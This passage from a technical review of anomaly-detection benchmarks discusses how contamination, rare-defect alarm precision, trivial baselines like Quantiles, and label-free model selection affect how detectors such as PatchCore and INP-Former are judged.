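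PatchCore's ability to locate defects fell more than its AUROC. With only 4% contamination, its AU-PRO dropped from 0.914 to 0.819. The thinning step may be responsible. It tends to keep patches far from the rest, which probably include the defective ones, and a similar defect in a new image then has a close match in the memory.

Hayashi, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-classification of one-class classification models using ranking correlation and nearest neighbor*, tried to tell from a finished detector whether its training data contained anomalies. They trained hundreds of detectors on network records with known shares of attacks, had each detector rank the same set of records from most to least normal, and compared the rankings. Detectors trained on clean data were never confused with those trained on data containing 10% attacks. However, the method needs example detectors with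 known contamination, and making those requires labelled anomalies.

### Alarms at realistic defect rates

When defects are rare, most alarms can be false even if AUROC is high. With π as the share of OOD inputs, D as the detection rate and F as the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

π × D / (π × D + (1 − π) × F)

For a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, this gives:

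| Share of OOD inputs | Correct alarms |
|---|---|
| 73%, as in the MVTec AD test set | 98% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

If 1% of items are defective and nine in ten alarms should be correct, the false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.1%. MVTec AD is too small to show that a detector has achieved this, because a detector that raises no false alarms on all 467 normal test images could plausibly still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.6%.

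AUROC is also a poor guide when a missed defect is expensive. Baitieva and colleagues therefore fix the share of missed defects at 2% and report how many good items the detector accepts. On VAD, PatchCore and another detector, MMR, had nearly equal AUROCs of 0.880 and 0.876. At 2% missed defects, MMR accepted 27.6% of the good items and PatchCore accepted 16.5%, so inspectors using PatchCore would have to recheck the other 83.5%.

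### A trivial detector on a large benchmark

Röchner, Kammler and colleagues (2025) argue in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* that averaging results over many datasets can hide what matters. They wrote a detector called Quantiles in a few lines of code. It finds the range between the 5% and 95% quantiles of each feature in the training data. An input's anomaly score is the share of its features that fall outside these ranges.

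On ADBench, with only normal data for training, Quantiles had the second-best average rank of five methods. It was behind DTE, a method based on diffusion, and slightly ahead of Deep SVDD, the one-class SVM and GOAD, which predicts transformations. None of these differences was statistically significant.

But Quantiles can't detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring. For the ring with radii 1 and 2, both coordinates have a normal range of about −1.68 to 1.68, so every point in the hole gets the best possible score. Quantiles still has an AUROC of 0.86 in the 6 by 6 box.

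This shows that a detector can get a good average rank while ignoring every relationship between features. The more complex methods may still be useful, since a difference that isn't significant on average may be large on some of the datasets. Some benchmark data may also be faulty. *When Identical Rows Disagree* (2026) checks 690 one-class tables for test anomalies that exactly match normal training rows, and for identical test rows with opposite labels. A detector has to give identical rows the same score, so it can't achieve a perfect AUROC when their labels conflict.

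Röchner and colleagues propose grouping applications into *scenarios* that share properties relevant to detection, such as the type of data, the type of anomaly, the time available and the cost of each error. Researchers would then compare methods only within a scenario. ADBench's experiments with artificial anomalies support this. Nearest neighbours did best on anomalies far from all the data, while the local outlier factor, which compares a point's density with that of its neighbours, did best on points that are unusual only compared with those around them.

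More scenarios give researchers more chances to find one where their method wins. Röchner and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that researchers should choose the measure based on the scenario, not the method. That only helps if the community agrees on the scenarios before anyone sees the results.

### Choosing a detector without labels

The false-alarm rate alone isn't enough to rank detectors, and a ranking based on Steinwart and colleagues' risk depends on the chosen reference distribution. Röchner and colleagues write that existing methods for choosing a model without labels "provide limited benefit".

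As a compromise, Baitieva and colleagues suggest that users who know of at least one kind of defect could use it to choose the settings and keep the other kinds for the test. The test would then show whether those settings also work for unfamiliar defects.

Röchner and colleagues would instead use labelled datasets from the same scenario and adopt whatever worked best there. INP-Former provides a warning about this. Luo and colleagues settled on six prototypes using MVTec AD and VisA, and Liang and Osorio Rivera compared that setting with a single prototype:

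| Dataset | AUROC, one prototype | AUROC, six prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| VisA | 0.973 | 0.989 |
| MVTec AD 2, public test set | 0.658 | 0.634 |

The results on MVTec AD 2 come from a single random seed, but one prototype also improved AU-PRO on both hidden test sets. All three datasets show manufactured goods with mostly small defects, so they could easily count as one scenario. Narrower scenarios might make such choices more reliable, but each would have fewer labelled datasets to learn from.
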